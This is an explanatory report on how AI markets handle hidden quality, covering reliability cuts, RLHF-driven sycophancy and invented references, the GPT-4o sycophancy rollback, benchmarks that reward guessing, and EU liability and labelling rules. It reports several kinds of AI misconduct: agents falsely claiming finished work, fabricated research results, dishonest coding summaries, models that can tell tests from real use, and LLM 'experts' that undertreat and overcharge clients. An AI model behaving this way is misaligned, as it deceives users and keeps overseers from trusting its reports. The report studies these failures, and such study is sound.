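Several features of the AI market give sellers more reason to keep quality up. Large customers can test a model on their own past work, and can often leave quickly if the results are bad. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, according to Kahn, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter make switching easier by offering hundreds of models through one standard connection.

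Buyers also have more good alternatives than they used to. Raman and colleagues found that the gap between the top model and the tenth fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. Rivals are also quick to point out a competitor's problems. Axios reported that during the complaints about Claude Code, OpenAI courted frustrated developers and presented itself as the steadier choice.

But many customers don't seem to compare models continuously. In any given month, more than half of the firms that Demirer and colleagues studied used only one model, and most of the others sent over 90% of their usage to one. Such a firm could switch easily but might never learn that it should. Rivals can also use unfounded complaints in their advertising as easily as true ones.

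Some customers are giving up the freedom to leave. Kahn reports that Anthropic is encouraging businesses to sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending in return for lower prices. A customer with such a contract can still cut spending above the minimum, but can't carry out a threat to leave altogether until the contract ends.

### Whether careful buyers protect the rest

A few careful buyers can protect everyone else if the seller has to treat all buyers alike. *Quality-Ensuring Profits* argues that this can work even without repeat business, because a firm wants to keep the buyers who can recognise quality. With the same costs as before, suppose the price is 18 and a quarter of buyers can check the work before paying. Good work earns 12 per buyer. Poor work earns 16 from each buyer who can't check and nothing from the rest, so it also averages 12. If more than a quarter of buyers can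 check, good work earns more.

The protection is weaker when careful buyers can check only after use and don't tell anyone what they find. Suppose a tenth of a seller's customers test everything and leave after one bad period, while the others notice a cut one time in 50. The margin needed falls from 22 to 13.6, which is still high because the seller can keep selling poor work to the rest after the careful customers leave. If the careful customers publish their results and everybody acts on them, the margin needed falls to 0.44.

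Private tests by large companies may therefore do little to help ordinary subscribers. The companies may also test different tasks from the ones subscribers use the model for. A bank that checks how well a model writes code won't discover that the model's medical advice has got worse.

The protection fails completely if the seller can recognise careful customers and serve only them well. AI companies can serve customers differently in many ways. They sell the same model through an API and through apps, offer different usage limits, and choose default settings that only experts change. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, users who had chosen high effort themselves kept it. These differences often have ordinary explanations, and they don't show that a company is using them to hide a cut in reliability.

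### What companies and customers have done

Anthropic made the clearest documented choice of speed over quality when it lowered the default effort in Claude Code. It announced that change to users, so the change doesn't fit the theory, in which the seller cuts quality secretly. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning doesn't fit either, because Anthropic says it was an accident.

There is much less evidence about routine decisions. AI companies don't generally publish how often they route requests to cheaper models, or how error rates on customers' real work change over time. Routing an easy question to a small model can save money without making the answer worse, but without grades for the answers, an outsider can't tell whether a company is also routing questions that the small model answers worse.

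Customers respond to price. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a host raises its price for a model by 10%, it loses slightly more than 10% of its usage. Some companies were reconsidering their AI spending and looking at cheaper models in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). But customers can see a price, while they have to discover a drop in quality for themselves, and researchers have not yet estimated how usage responds to such a drop.

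Many customers also pay far more than they need to for the same benchmark scores. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores, yet handled less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter. Some of the extra price could be the premium for a trusted name that Shapiro's theory predicts. Customers may also be paying for speed, for features or for abilities that the benchmarks don't measure.

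The Claude Code complaints led some heavy users to cancel, but Anthropic's revenue for the half-year that included those complaints was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Because demand was growing so fast, the revenue figure is little help in estimating how many customers left because of the problems, or how many would have left if Anthropic had never admitted them.

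## Honesty as a quality that buyers cannot check

Sellers cut reliability to save money, but an AI model can mislead its users even when that saves no one money. Ordinary training can make a model less honest, and customers may like it better as a result.

In this section, an answer is honest if it reflects the model's evidence and how reliable that evidence is. An honest answer can be wrong. If a model reports being 60% sure and is right on 60% of such questions, its wrong answers to the other 40% are honest too. An answer can also be accurate without being honest, as when a model presents a lucky guess as fact.

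Accuracy is easier to buy than honesty because it is easier to check. A customer with an answer key can mark 200 answers and count the mistakes. To judge honesty, the customer also needs to know what information the model had, which the answer doesn't show. The people who most need an honest answer are also poorly equipped to recognise one. For example, people who ask a chatbot to assess their business plan usually can't judge the plan well themselves, so they may not notice that its praise is undeserved.

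Three kinds of dishonesty matter most to buyers:

- Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.
- Unfounded confidence is stating a guess as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which offered three different birthdays for one of the paper's authors in three attempts. All three were wrong, and the question had asked for an answer only if the model knew it.
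- A false report of finished work is a claim by an AI agent that it has, say, run the tests when it hasn't.

Users can run some easy checks. Someone who describes a quarrel in two separate chats, once from each side, and is told both times that they were entirely right has reason to think the chatbot sides with whoever is asking. Asking for the birthday twice would have exposed DeepSeek's guesses, but a model that gives the same wrong date every time would pass that check.

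### How a rater's blind spot becomes a reward

Developers first train an LLM to predict text and then adjust it to be useful. One common method for the second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will pick. It gives every answer a score.
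3. The developer trains the assistant to write answers that score well.

The third step needs far more ratings than people could supply, so the reward model provides them instead, and it also reproduces people's mistakes.

Suppose raters catch nine in ten arithmetic slips but only one in ten invented references. Answers with slips usually lose, so the assistant learns to avoid slips. An invented reference usually escapes notice and makes an answer look well researched. Suppose such answers beat honest ones without references in 70 of 100 comparisons. Reward models commonly assume that

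P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores. A 70% win rate gives the answer with the invented reference a lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The assistant then learns to invent references, although nobody wanted that.

Raters' preferences matter as well as the errors they miss. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference. Developers can avoid part of the problem by rewarding correctness directly in mathematics or in code that has good tests, but they can't easily do this for something like marriage advice.

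### More convincing without being more accurate

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this kind of training affects people's judgement. They used two small models, which are weak by current standards. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the arguments, with three minutes for each argument, and ten students with Python experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each program. The evaluators didn't know whether the work came from before or after the training.

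| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. They used the full three minutes before and after the model's training, so they weren't being lazy. The trained model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

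The study's design partly explains the result for programs. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of code to train a reward model. Their evaluators mostly wrote simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed two simple tests, and it isn't surprising that the model learned to pass them. The results for questions don't have this weakness. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. These experiments don't show how often today's models mislead people.

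### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a version of this problem with a product that 500 million people used each week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

The update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the click-based reward had probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

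Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users. In such trials it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. The results suggested people liked the new version. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

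The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of a chatbot that praised almost any idea and supported delusions.

Users therefore noticed within days, although the test users had liked the same model. Both can happen if, for example, 95% of users click thumbs-up slightly more often and 5% are appalled. The average rating rises, but 5% of 500 million users is 25 million people, enough to cause a scandal.

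The flattery was also crude enough to notice from one example, such as lavish praise for an obviously terrible idea. Claude's users could likewise notice a fault from one Thai character in an English reply. A milder change might have raised the ratings without complaints. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before this update, so the episode is weak evidence that users would notice the ordinary amount of flattery.

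Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI admitting that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records how users feel when they read an answer, but the harm from bad advice may come months later.

### Flattery that users take for honesty

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and then tested its effect on 2,405 people. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. All the posts were chosen because other users had judged that the writer had behaved badly, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.

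The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. For general advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models' average lead there was 48%, which also seems to be in percentage points and would put them at about 87%.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. Some talked to a model that endorsed what they had done, and others to one that disapproved. Afterward, those with the endorsing model were about one point more convinced on a seven-point scale that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

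Across the experiments, participants also rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher. They were about 13% more inclined to return to the sycophantic models, and their trust in the models' integrity was 6% to 9% higher. They often described these models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A company that asked its customers to rate honesty would therefore have wrongly ranked the sycophantic models as more honest.

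A seller loses nothing when customers miss an ordinary drop in quality, but it may gain business from sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

These numbers have limitations. The study had no neutral model, so it compared endorsement with disapproval, and many people would enjoy endorsement more. Nobody judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right. The other two experiments avoid this second problem because they used dilemmas in which the forum had already found the person at fault, and they gave similar results. All three experiments measured intentions after one conversation, not whether people came back. A user whose marriage got worse after months of bad advice might think differently about the chatbot if they connected the two.

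When people were told that an AI wrote the advice, they trusted it less than the same words attributed to a human, but it changed their judgement just as much.

### Tests that reward guessing

Even a developer that ignored user ratings would have a reason to train overconfident models, because most benchmarks reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. The first three columns below give the paper's figures per 100 questions, and the others show the total score under different penalties for a wrong answer.

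| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | No penalty | Lose 1 point | Lose 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| One that never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini scores higher on ordinary accuracy than the more careful model, despite giving almost three times as many wrong answers. With any real penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini scores much lower, and even the more careful model would have scored better by refusing every question.

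If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and no answer scores zero, a model gains on average from answering only when its probability of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess in a pub quiz but decline to answer when it is unsure of a lift's load limit.

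The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 that they would lose three or nine points for a wrong answer, and all four still scored below zero. The researchers also tested a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the remedy lowered all four models' accuracy, so a developer trying to rank high on a leaderboard would drop it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the remedy raised all four models' scores at every penalty.

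Benchmarks only partly explain why models make things up. Even a model that learned from error-free text would tend to make up answers about facts that appear only once in that text, because it has no pattern to learn them from. Scoring rules help explain why later training doesn't stop this.

### Would customers accept "I don't know"?

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues in an essay carried by Live Science that users would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports a second objection, that measuring uncertainty could take much more computing power.

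The 30% figure has a weak basis. Xing calls it a conservative estimate from the paper's analysis of training data, but the paper's comparable figure is hypothetical. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before further training. Questions about strangers' birthdays also aren't typical of what people ask chatbots. The objection about cost is stronger, because the remedy that Kalai and colleagues tested needs two answers and a comparison for each question.

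Their results also let us roughly estimate which customers would want a more cautious model. Without the remedy, GPT-5 got about 49 of every 100 questions right and 44 wrong, and declined to answer 7. With it, GPT-5 got 42 right and 14 wrong, and declined 44. The customer gives up seven right answers to avoid 30 wrong ones. Ignoring the extra computing, that is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than 7/30, or about 23%, of the benefit from a right one.

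Most serious uses must easily exceed that threshold. A wrong drug dose does far more harm than a quarter of the good a right one does. But the customer sees all 37 extra refusals and none of the 30 errors they prevented. Someone comparing the two versions for an afternoon could easily conclude that the cautious one is stupid. So Xing may be right about how a lot of customers would behave, even if most of them would be better off with the cautious model.

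### False reports of finished work

People give a job to an AI agent so they don't have to follow every step, and then rely on its summary. A rater who reads the summary but not the record of what the agent did will tend to reward reports of success.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* cites OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), which reports that in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI employees, the GPT-5.6 Sol model did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include making up research results. Forkast describes another case from the system card, in which the model claimed in a research draft to have done work it hadn't.

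At ten tasks per working day, a rate of one in 400 means about one incident every eight weeks. The rate covers every kind of objectionable action, so false reports must be rarer. It was higher than GPT-5.5's rate, though, so newer models don't always behave better.

Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The tests were presumably designed to tempt a model into lying, so neither figure is a good guide to how often the models lie in ordinary work.

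### Customers who pay for errors

Some customers have wanted accuracy from the start. Jasper sells AI writing tools and offers models from several developers. Orlick of Jasper told Fortune (2023) that the company might suggest Anthropic's model to customers worried about accuracy, while other customers were delighted when the AI came up with angles they would never have thought of. The same company can profitably sell to both groups because invention is a fault in a contract summary but can be an advantage in an advertising slogan.

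Businesses also suffer directly when a model invents something. *New sources of inaccuracy* mentions Air Canada, whose chatbot misled a customer, and OpenAI's Whisper, which put fabricated content into transcripts of medical conversations. A company that has dealt with such a case has good reason to pay for a model that admits uncertainty.

Such a company has a real choice. In spring 2026, Live in the Future listed hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The rate is a model's wrong answers as a share of all the questions it did not get right. It was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also scored slightly higher than the other two on a general index of ability, so a buyer who looked only at that index would have picked the model most prone to bluffing.

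Developers also seem to think that honesty attracts buyers. In 2025, OpenAI listed fewer hallucinations and less sycophancy among the main advances of GPT-5. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly better than Sonnet 4.6 on both. Discouraging or moralising replies became slightly more common, so a developer can overcorrect.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded honestly to questions with a false premise 80.0% of the time, up from 76.0% for the best earlier model. When a prompt referred to material that wasn't there, it avoided inventing the material 93.8% of the time, up from 80.8%. On a test of honesty under pressure, it only matched the previous best, at 95.4%. Earlier models often made up the output of tools they didn't have, while Mythos Preview explained that it lacked the tool.

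These are the developers' own tests, and models may behave better when they can tell they are being tested. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal workings could largely distinguish tests from real use, although this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

A business can run a similar test on its own files by asking a model about 100 clauses that aren't in its contracts and counting how many the model describes anyway. The business knows the right answer in advance, and the questions look like ordinary work. A person who asks a chatbot whether they were right to walk out on their family has no known answer to check the reply against.

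## What liability, disclosure and guarantees change

Buyers who can't judge a piece of work may still buy it if the seller is liable when it fails. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested how much difference liability makes when the expert, the client or both are AI.

### The expert-services game

Four experts compete for four clients. Each client has a problem that is equally likely to be large or small, and only the expert can tell which. A full treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only a small problem. The client gets 10 if the problem is solved and nothing if it isn't, and has to pay either way. Clients see every expert's prices for both treatments before they choose, and they can stay out and collect 1.6 instead.

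An expert, like a mechanic, can cheat in three ways. They can undertreat a large problem, overtreat a small one, or overcharge, which here means billing for the full treatment after giving the cheap one. Undertreatment does the most damage, because the client loses 10 and the expert saves only 4. Overcharging only moves money from the client to the expert, so nothing is wasted.

Erlei compared three conditions. With no rule, experts could do and charge what they liked. With verifiable treatment, clients could see which treatment they got, so experts couldn't overcharge. With liability, experts had to solve the problem, so they couldn't undertreat.

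With no rule, a selfish expert will always give the cheap treatment and charge for the full one. The client pays the price *p* every time but gets the 10 only half the time, so expects 5 − *p*. With prices in whole numbers, that beats staying out only if *p* is 3 or less. With liability, the client expects 10 − *p* and should accept any price up to 8. Verifiable treatment could also work if the expert earned the same profit on both treatments, for example with prices of 3 and 7, because the expert would then gain nothing by cheating.

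| Rule | Cheating still possible | AI clients who hired an AI expert | Human clients who hired a human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three kinds | 0% | 66% |
| Verifiable treatment | Undertreatment, overtreatment | 0% | 66% |
| Liability | Overtreatment, overcharging | 100% | 78% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, played both the clients and the experts in the AI markets. Without liability, no client hired an expert in any of the simulations, even when Erlei had told the experts to be fair, because the clients couldn't see that instruction and the prices were too high to justify the risk. With liability, every client hired one. Experts with no stated goal, or told to maximise their own income, still overcharged whenever they could, but clients earned 3 each on average, nearly twice what they would have got by staying out.

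### Human clients and revealed goals

People were more trusting than the AI clients, and their trust in human experts was mostly justified, since only about 30% of those experts planned to cheat any of their clients. With no rule in place, between 44% and 50% of people hired an AI expert told to maximise its owner's income. Under liability, people hired AI experts about as often as human ones.

Liability did not keep prices down, however. Two of the three versions of the AI expert charged 8 under liability. A group of four clients earned 7.6 in total from them, compared with 10.1 from human experts.

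One version had seen the choices of 300 clients in the human market. Under verifiable treatment, it set prices of 4 and 8, which gave it a profit of 2 on either treatment and so no reason to cheat. 67% of people hired an expert like this. It still gave all of them the cheap treatment, so a client who relied on its incentives to predict its behavior would have been wrong.

Erlei then let human experts hand their decisions to Claude and choose its goal, such as making the most money for the expert, making the most for both sides together, or being fair. With no other rule, 66% of clients hired an expert when the goals were hidden and 80% did when the goals were disclosed. The share who hired a self-interested AI fell from 53% to 11%, while the share who hired one that maximised the joint total rose from 20% to 58%. Total income rose from 52% to 74% of the possible maximum. Under liability,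 disclosing the goals made no significant difference to total income.

Disclosing goals may be a low-cost alternative to liability, but the experts in Erlei's study chose their goals without knowing that clients might see them, and Erlei guaranteed that the stated goals were the real ones. A company that writes "our AI puts you first" on its website gives no such guarantee, and Erlei expects that without regulation, clients would mostly dismiss such statements as "cheap talk".

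### Trading more than once

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the AI markets with GPT-5.1. With liability, every client again entered the market. Without it, the market collapsed as before, with two exceptions. Experts told to maximise the joint total attracted almost every client, but only by charging so little that they lost money. And when treatment was verifiable, all clients hired experts with no stated goal, who charged 4 and 7. Those prices made the cheap treatment more profitable, and the experts gave it to everyone. The clients seem to have focused on the low prices and ignored the incentive they created for the expert.

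Erlei and Meub also ran markets for 16 rounds, without liability. Prices fell in the early rounds and most clients began to buy, but self-interested experts still planned to undertreat nearly every large problem. Letting clients recognise experts from earlier rounds raised the four clients' combined income from $103 to $184 when the experts had no stated goal. But when the experts were self-interested, it cut that income from $160 to $55, less than the $102 the clients could have had by staying out of the market. A buyer who sends an AI agent to shop for services shouldn't count on the agent to punish a seller that has cheated it before.

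Liability looks better in both studies than it can be in practice. A liable expert in the game could not leave the problem unsolved, so clients never had to notice a failure, prove it or hire a lawyer.

### What EU product liability covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It applies to products put on the EU market after 8 December 2026 (the original text said 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026). Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). Developers change their models often, so this exception could apply to many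 AI systems.

Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of harm:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work.

Under the EU's product liability directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. According to its preamble, fitness for use is not the test, and purely financial loss doesn't trigger liability. The directive therefore doesn't cover work that is merely poor. An EU ministry that received a report like Deloitte's would have no claim under the directive, and neither would a shop whose chatbot started giving more wrong answers. A subscriber also can't call a model defective just because a better version exists.

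Even physical harm isn't always enough for a claim under the directive. Its preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, so a reader who was poisoned because an electronic herb guide had the wrong photos couldn't use the directive against the guide's publisher. If a chatbot gave similarly wrong advice, the reader could argue that the software was defective, and the developer could reply that the advice was only information. Courts will have to decide when a chatbot's output counts as information.

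For harm that does qualify, the directive addresses the seller's advantage in knowledge. If an injured person has a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. A court must also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if the claimant shows it is likely but technical complexity makes proof excessively hard. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. It can't use its terms of service to escape liability to the injured person, and it remains responsible for defects from updates under its control.

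This gives developers a reason to prevent dangerous errors that customers would never have spotted before buying, but little reason to prevent mundane ones, such as a weak summary or a wrong date in a sales report. For mundane errors, the directive does not change existing rights under contract and national law, so the buyer has to rely on what the seller promised.

### Labels under the AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act concerns provenance. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the article has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Developers must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. For systems on the market before 2 August, developers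 had until 2 December to add the marks.

Businesses that use AI must label deepfakes visibly. They must also label AI text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, such as politics or health.

These duties address deception about where content came from. They don't help a buyer judge whether the content is good, and much paid work doesn't need a visible label. In guidelines adopted in July, the European Commission (2026) lists fantasy novels written by AI and client advice that a consultant has altered with AI among the exempt texts, so the client in a case like Deloitte's would still have to ask whether AI was used. Computer code is exempt even from the machine-readable marks.

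One exception to the text label does concern quality. A publisher can leave the label off if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission's guidelines require the reviewer to know the subject and at least check the facts, so a spell-check isn't enough. Since readers tend to rate writing lower when it's labelled as AI, some publishers may pay for fact-checking to avoid the label. But readers can't tell whether an unlabelled article is human work, AI work that somebody checked, or AI work whose publisher is breaking the law.

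### Who measures, and who pays

Buyers who want protection against merely poor work have to get it by contract or from a third party. The usual arrangements differ in who decides whether the work was good.

| Arrangement | Who usually measures quality | Who pays for the measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per result | The seller's software or the buyer | Whoever does the counting |
| Refund | The buyer, who has to find the fault | The buyer, mostly in time |
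| Uptime guarantee | The seller | The seller |
| Insurance | The insurer | The policyholder, through the premium |
| Certification | The certifier | Usually the seller |
| Independent testing | An outside tester | Donors, readers or the tester's other business |

**Payment per result** works well when both sides can recognise a result. A client could agree to pay for a mathematical proof only if Lean's kernel accepts it, provided someone first checks that the code states the right theorem.

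Most results are easier to fake. Suppose a company charges a shop for every customer query its AI resolves. A cheap model costs 5 cents per query and solves 60 in 100, while a better one costs 15 cents and solves 80. The better model earns the company more at any fee above 50 cents. But if the contract counts a query as resolved when the customer doesn't write back, and half the customers with unsolved problems give up, the company gets paid for 80 queries in 100 with the cheap model and 90 with the better one. The better model then earns more only if the fee is above $1. The shop can make the contract harder to exploit by contacting a random sample of the customers who didn't write back.

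The company can also pass difficult queries to the shop's own staff and collect fees for the easy ones. A contract for strategic advice may produce no measurable result before the bill is due.

**Refunds** depend on somebody finding the fault. If a seller with no repeat customers charges 10 for work that costs 6 to do well and 2 to do poorly, a full refund removes the incentive to do poor work only if buyers catch at least 40% of it. If they catch one poor job in ten, the seller would have to pay back 40, four times the price, for each one caught. Deloitte paid back about a fifth of its price, and only after an outsider had found the errors.

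Buyers can also cheat, by asking for a refund on a report or picture and keeping a copy. This gives sellers a reason to keep refunds small or to insist on deciding what counts as a fault.

### Guarantees of uptime

An uptime guarantee promises that a service will be available for a stated share of the time. A 99.9% guarantee allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. These guarantees are popular with engineers because a computer can measure uptime without checking the quality of the answers.

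A guarantee that covers only whether a service responds does not protect customers against a drop in quality. Claude Code kept answering while the bug deleted its reasoning, so such a guarantee would not have entitled customers to compensation. It could even lower quality, because a provider short of computing power can send some requests to a smaller model to keep answering on time.

A contract could guarantee quality instead. Suppose a provider promises 90% accuracy on 200 of the customer's own questions each month, and pays out if it gets 170 or fewer right. A provider that was still 90% accurate would pay in about one month in 60, through bad luck. One that had fallen to 85% would pay in about half of months. The guarantee would be a useful deterrent with few false alarms, but the customer has to write the questions, have someone grade the answers, and keep replacing questions that the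 provider may have learned to recognise.

### Insurance

An insurer that covers losses from AI errors has a strong reason to measure quality, because it loses money when it gets the measurement wrong. It can see claims from many customers, while each customer sees only its own. If it charged less to cover one model than another because of real claims, buyers could use the premiums to compare the losses from each model's errors, which a leaderboard can't show.

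Those premiums would still not reflect errors that nobody notices. If an invented reference goes unnoticed in a report for ten years, the insurer pays nothing for it. A model that makes obvious mistakes might therefore cost more to insure than one whose mistakes are plausible.

A policyholder can take advantage of the insurer by checking AI work less once the policy is in force. Insurers usually respond to this kind of problem by leaving part of each loss with the customer or by excluding some losses, so a buyer who relies on a seller's insurance needs to read the exclusions. AI also makes losses harder to spread, because one faulty update to a popular model could produce bad work at thousands of insured firms in the same week.

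### Certificates and outside tests

A certifier tests a product once and lets the seller advertise the result. When the seller pays, the certifier has a motive to be lenient, since a strict one may lose business to a rival. But it also has a motive to protect its reputation by being strict, because a good seller gains nothing from a certificate that everybody gets. Which motive is stronger probably depends on how often people discover that certified products are bad, which may be seldom when quality is hidden.

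A certificate can go out of date sooner for AI than for most products. A certificate for a kettle covers every kettle of that design, but a developer can change a model, its system prompt or its default effort the day after the test. An AI certificate would have to list the exact version and settings tested and expire when they change.

A certificate can be useful even if it is imperfect. In the experiment with AI lemons, the accuracy scores made a third of the bad systems look better than they were, but the scores still helped buyers choose better systems.

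Outside testers can test every day without the seller's permission, but they have trouble funding the work. Once a tester publishes a result, everybody can use it, so few people have a reason to pay. Some testers fund their work by selling something else, as Brown does with access to rival models, which gives readers a reason to ask what the tester gains from the result. Large buyers could share the cost of a common test and keep its questions private.

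Sellers can game outside tests by training on similar questions or by giving the tester's account better service than others get. Testers can make this favoritism harder by buying access under an ordinary customer's name. Chatbot Arena made gaming easier by letting a few companies test many versions in private and publish the best score.

### Why sellers don't reveal everything

In theory, good sellers should publish their test results even if no law requires it, just as the owners of the best goods would pay for an appraisal in Autor's account. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose four AI services are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accurate, and each can prove its figure for free.

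1. If all four keep quiet, buyers assume that each is average, or 75% accurate.
2. The services at 80% and 90% do better by publishing, so they do.
3. Buyers now know that a silent service is at 60% or 70%, and assume 65%.
4. The service at 70% publishes, and buyers correctly conclude that the silent one is the worst.

Economists call it unravelling when every seller except the worst reveals its quality, and buyers infer that a silent seller is the worst. This happens only if proving quality costs little, sellers can't lie, buyers know that every seller has a result to publish, and buyers take silence as bad news.

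The assumption that developers have a test result can easily be false. Suppose there are many services at each of the four levels, and half of those at each level have never been tested. Buyers can't tell an untested service from one whose developer is hiding a bad score. Developers who know their service is at 60% or 70% will now keep quiet, because services with no disclosed score average nearly 72%. A developer who expects a poor result can also skip the test and so have no score to hide. AI companies can often plausibly say they didn't know about a problem, since Anthropic's own tests missed real faults in both 2025 and 2026.

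Sellers can also publish accurate information that doesn't help buyers. A developer with 20 benchmark scores can advertise its best five, while its rivals advertise a different five. A buyer who wants to compare their services on tax questions then learns almost nothing. Publishing can also hurt a seller by showing rivals where its product is weak, or by giving customers a figure to quote in a complaint.

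Buyers may not take silence as bad news either. In one of Erlei's markets with no rule, every AI expert worked only for its owner's profit. When clients knew this, 56% hired an expert, compared with 70% when nobody mentioned the AI's goal. This isn't a direct test of the theory, because Erlei had imposed the silence and clients had no reason to think that a seller was hiding something. But a seller whose AI had that goal would have attracted more clients by not mentioning it.
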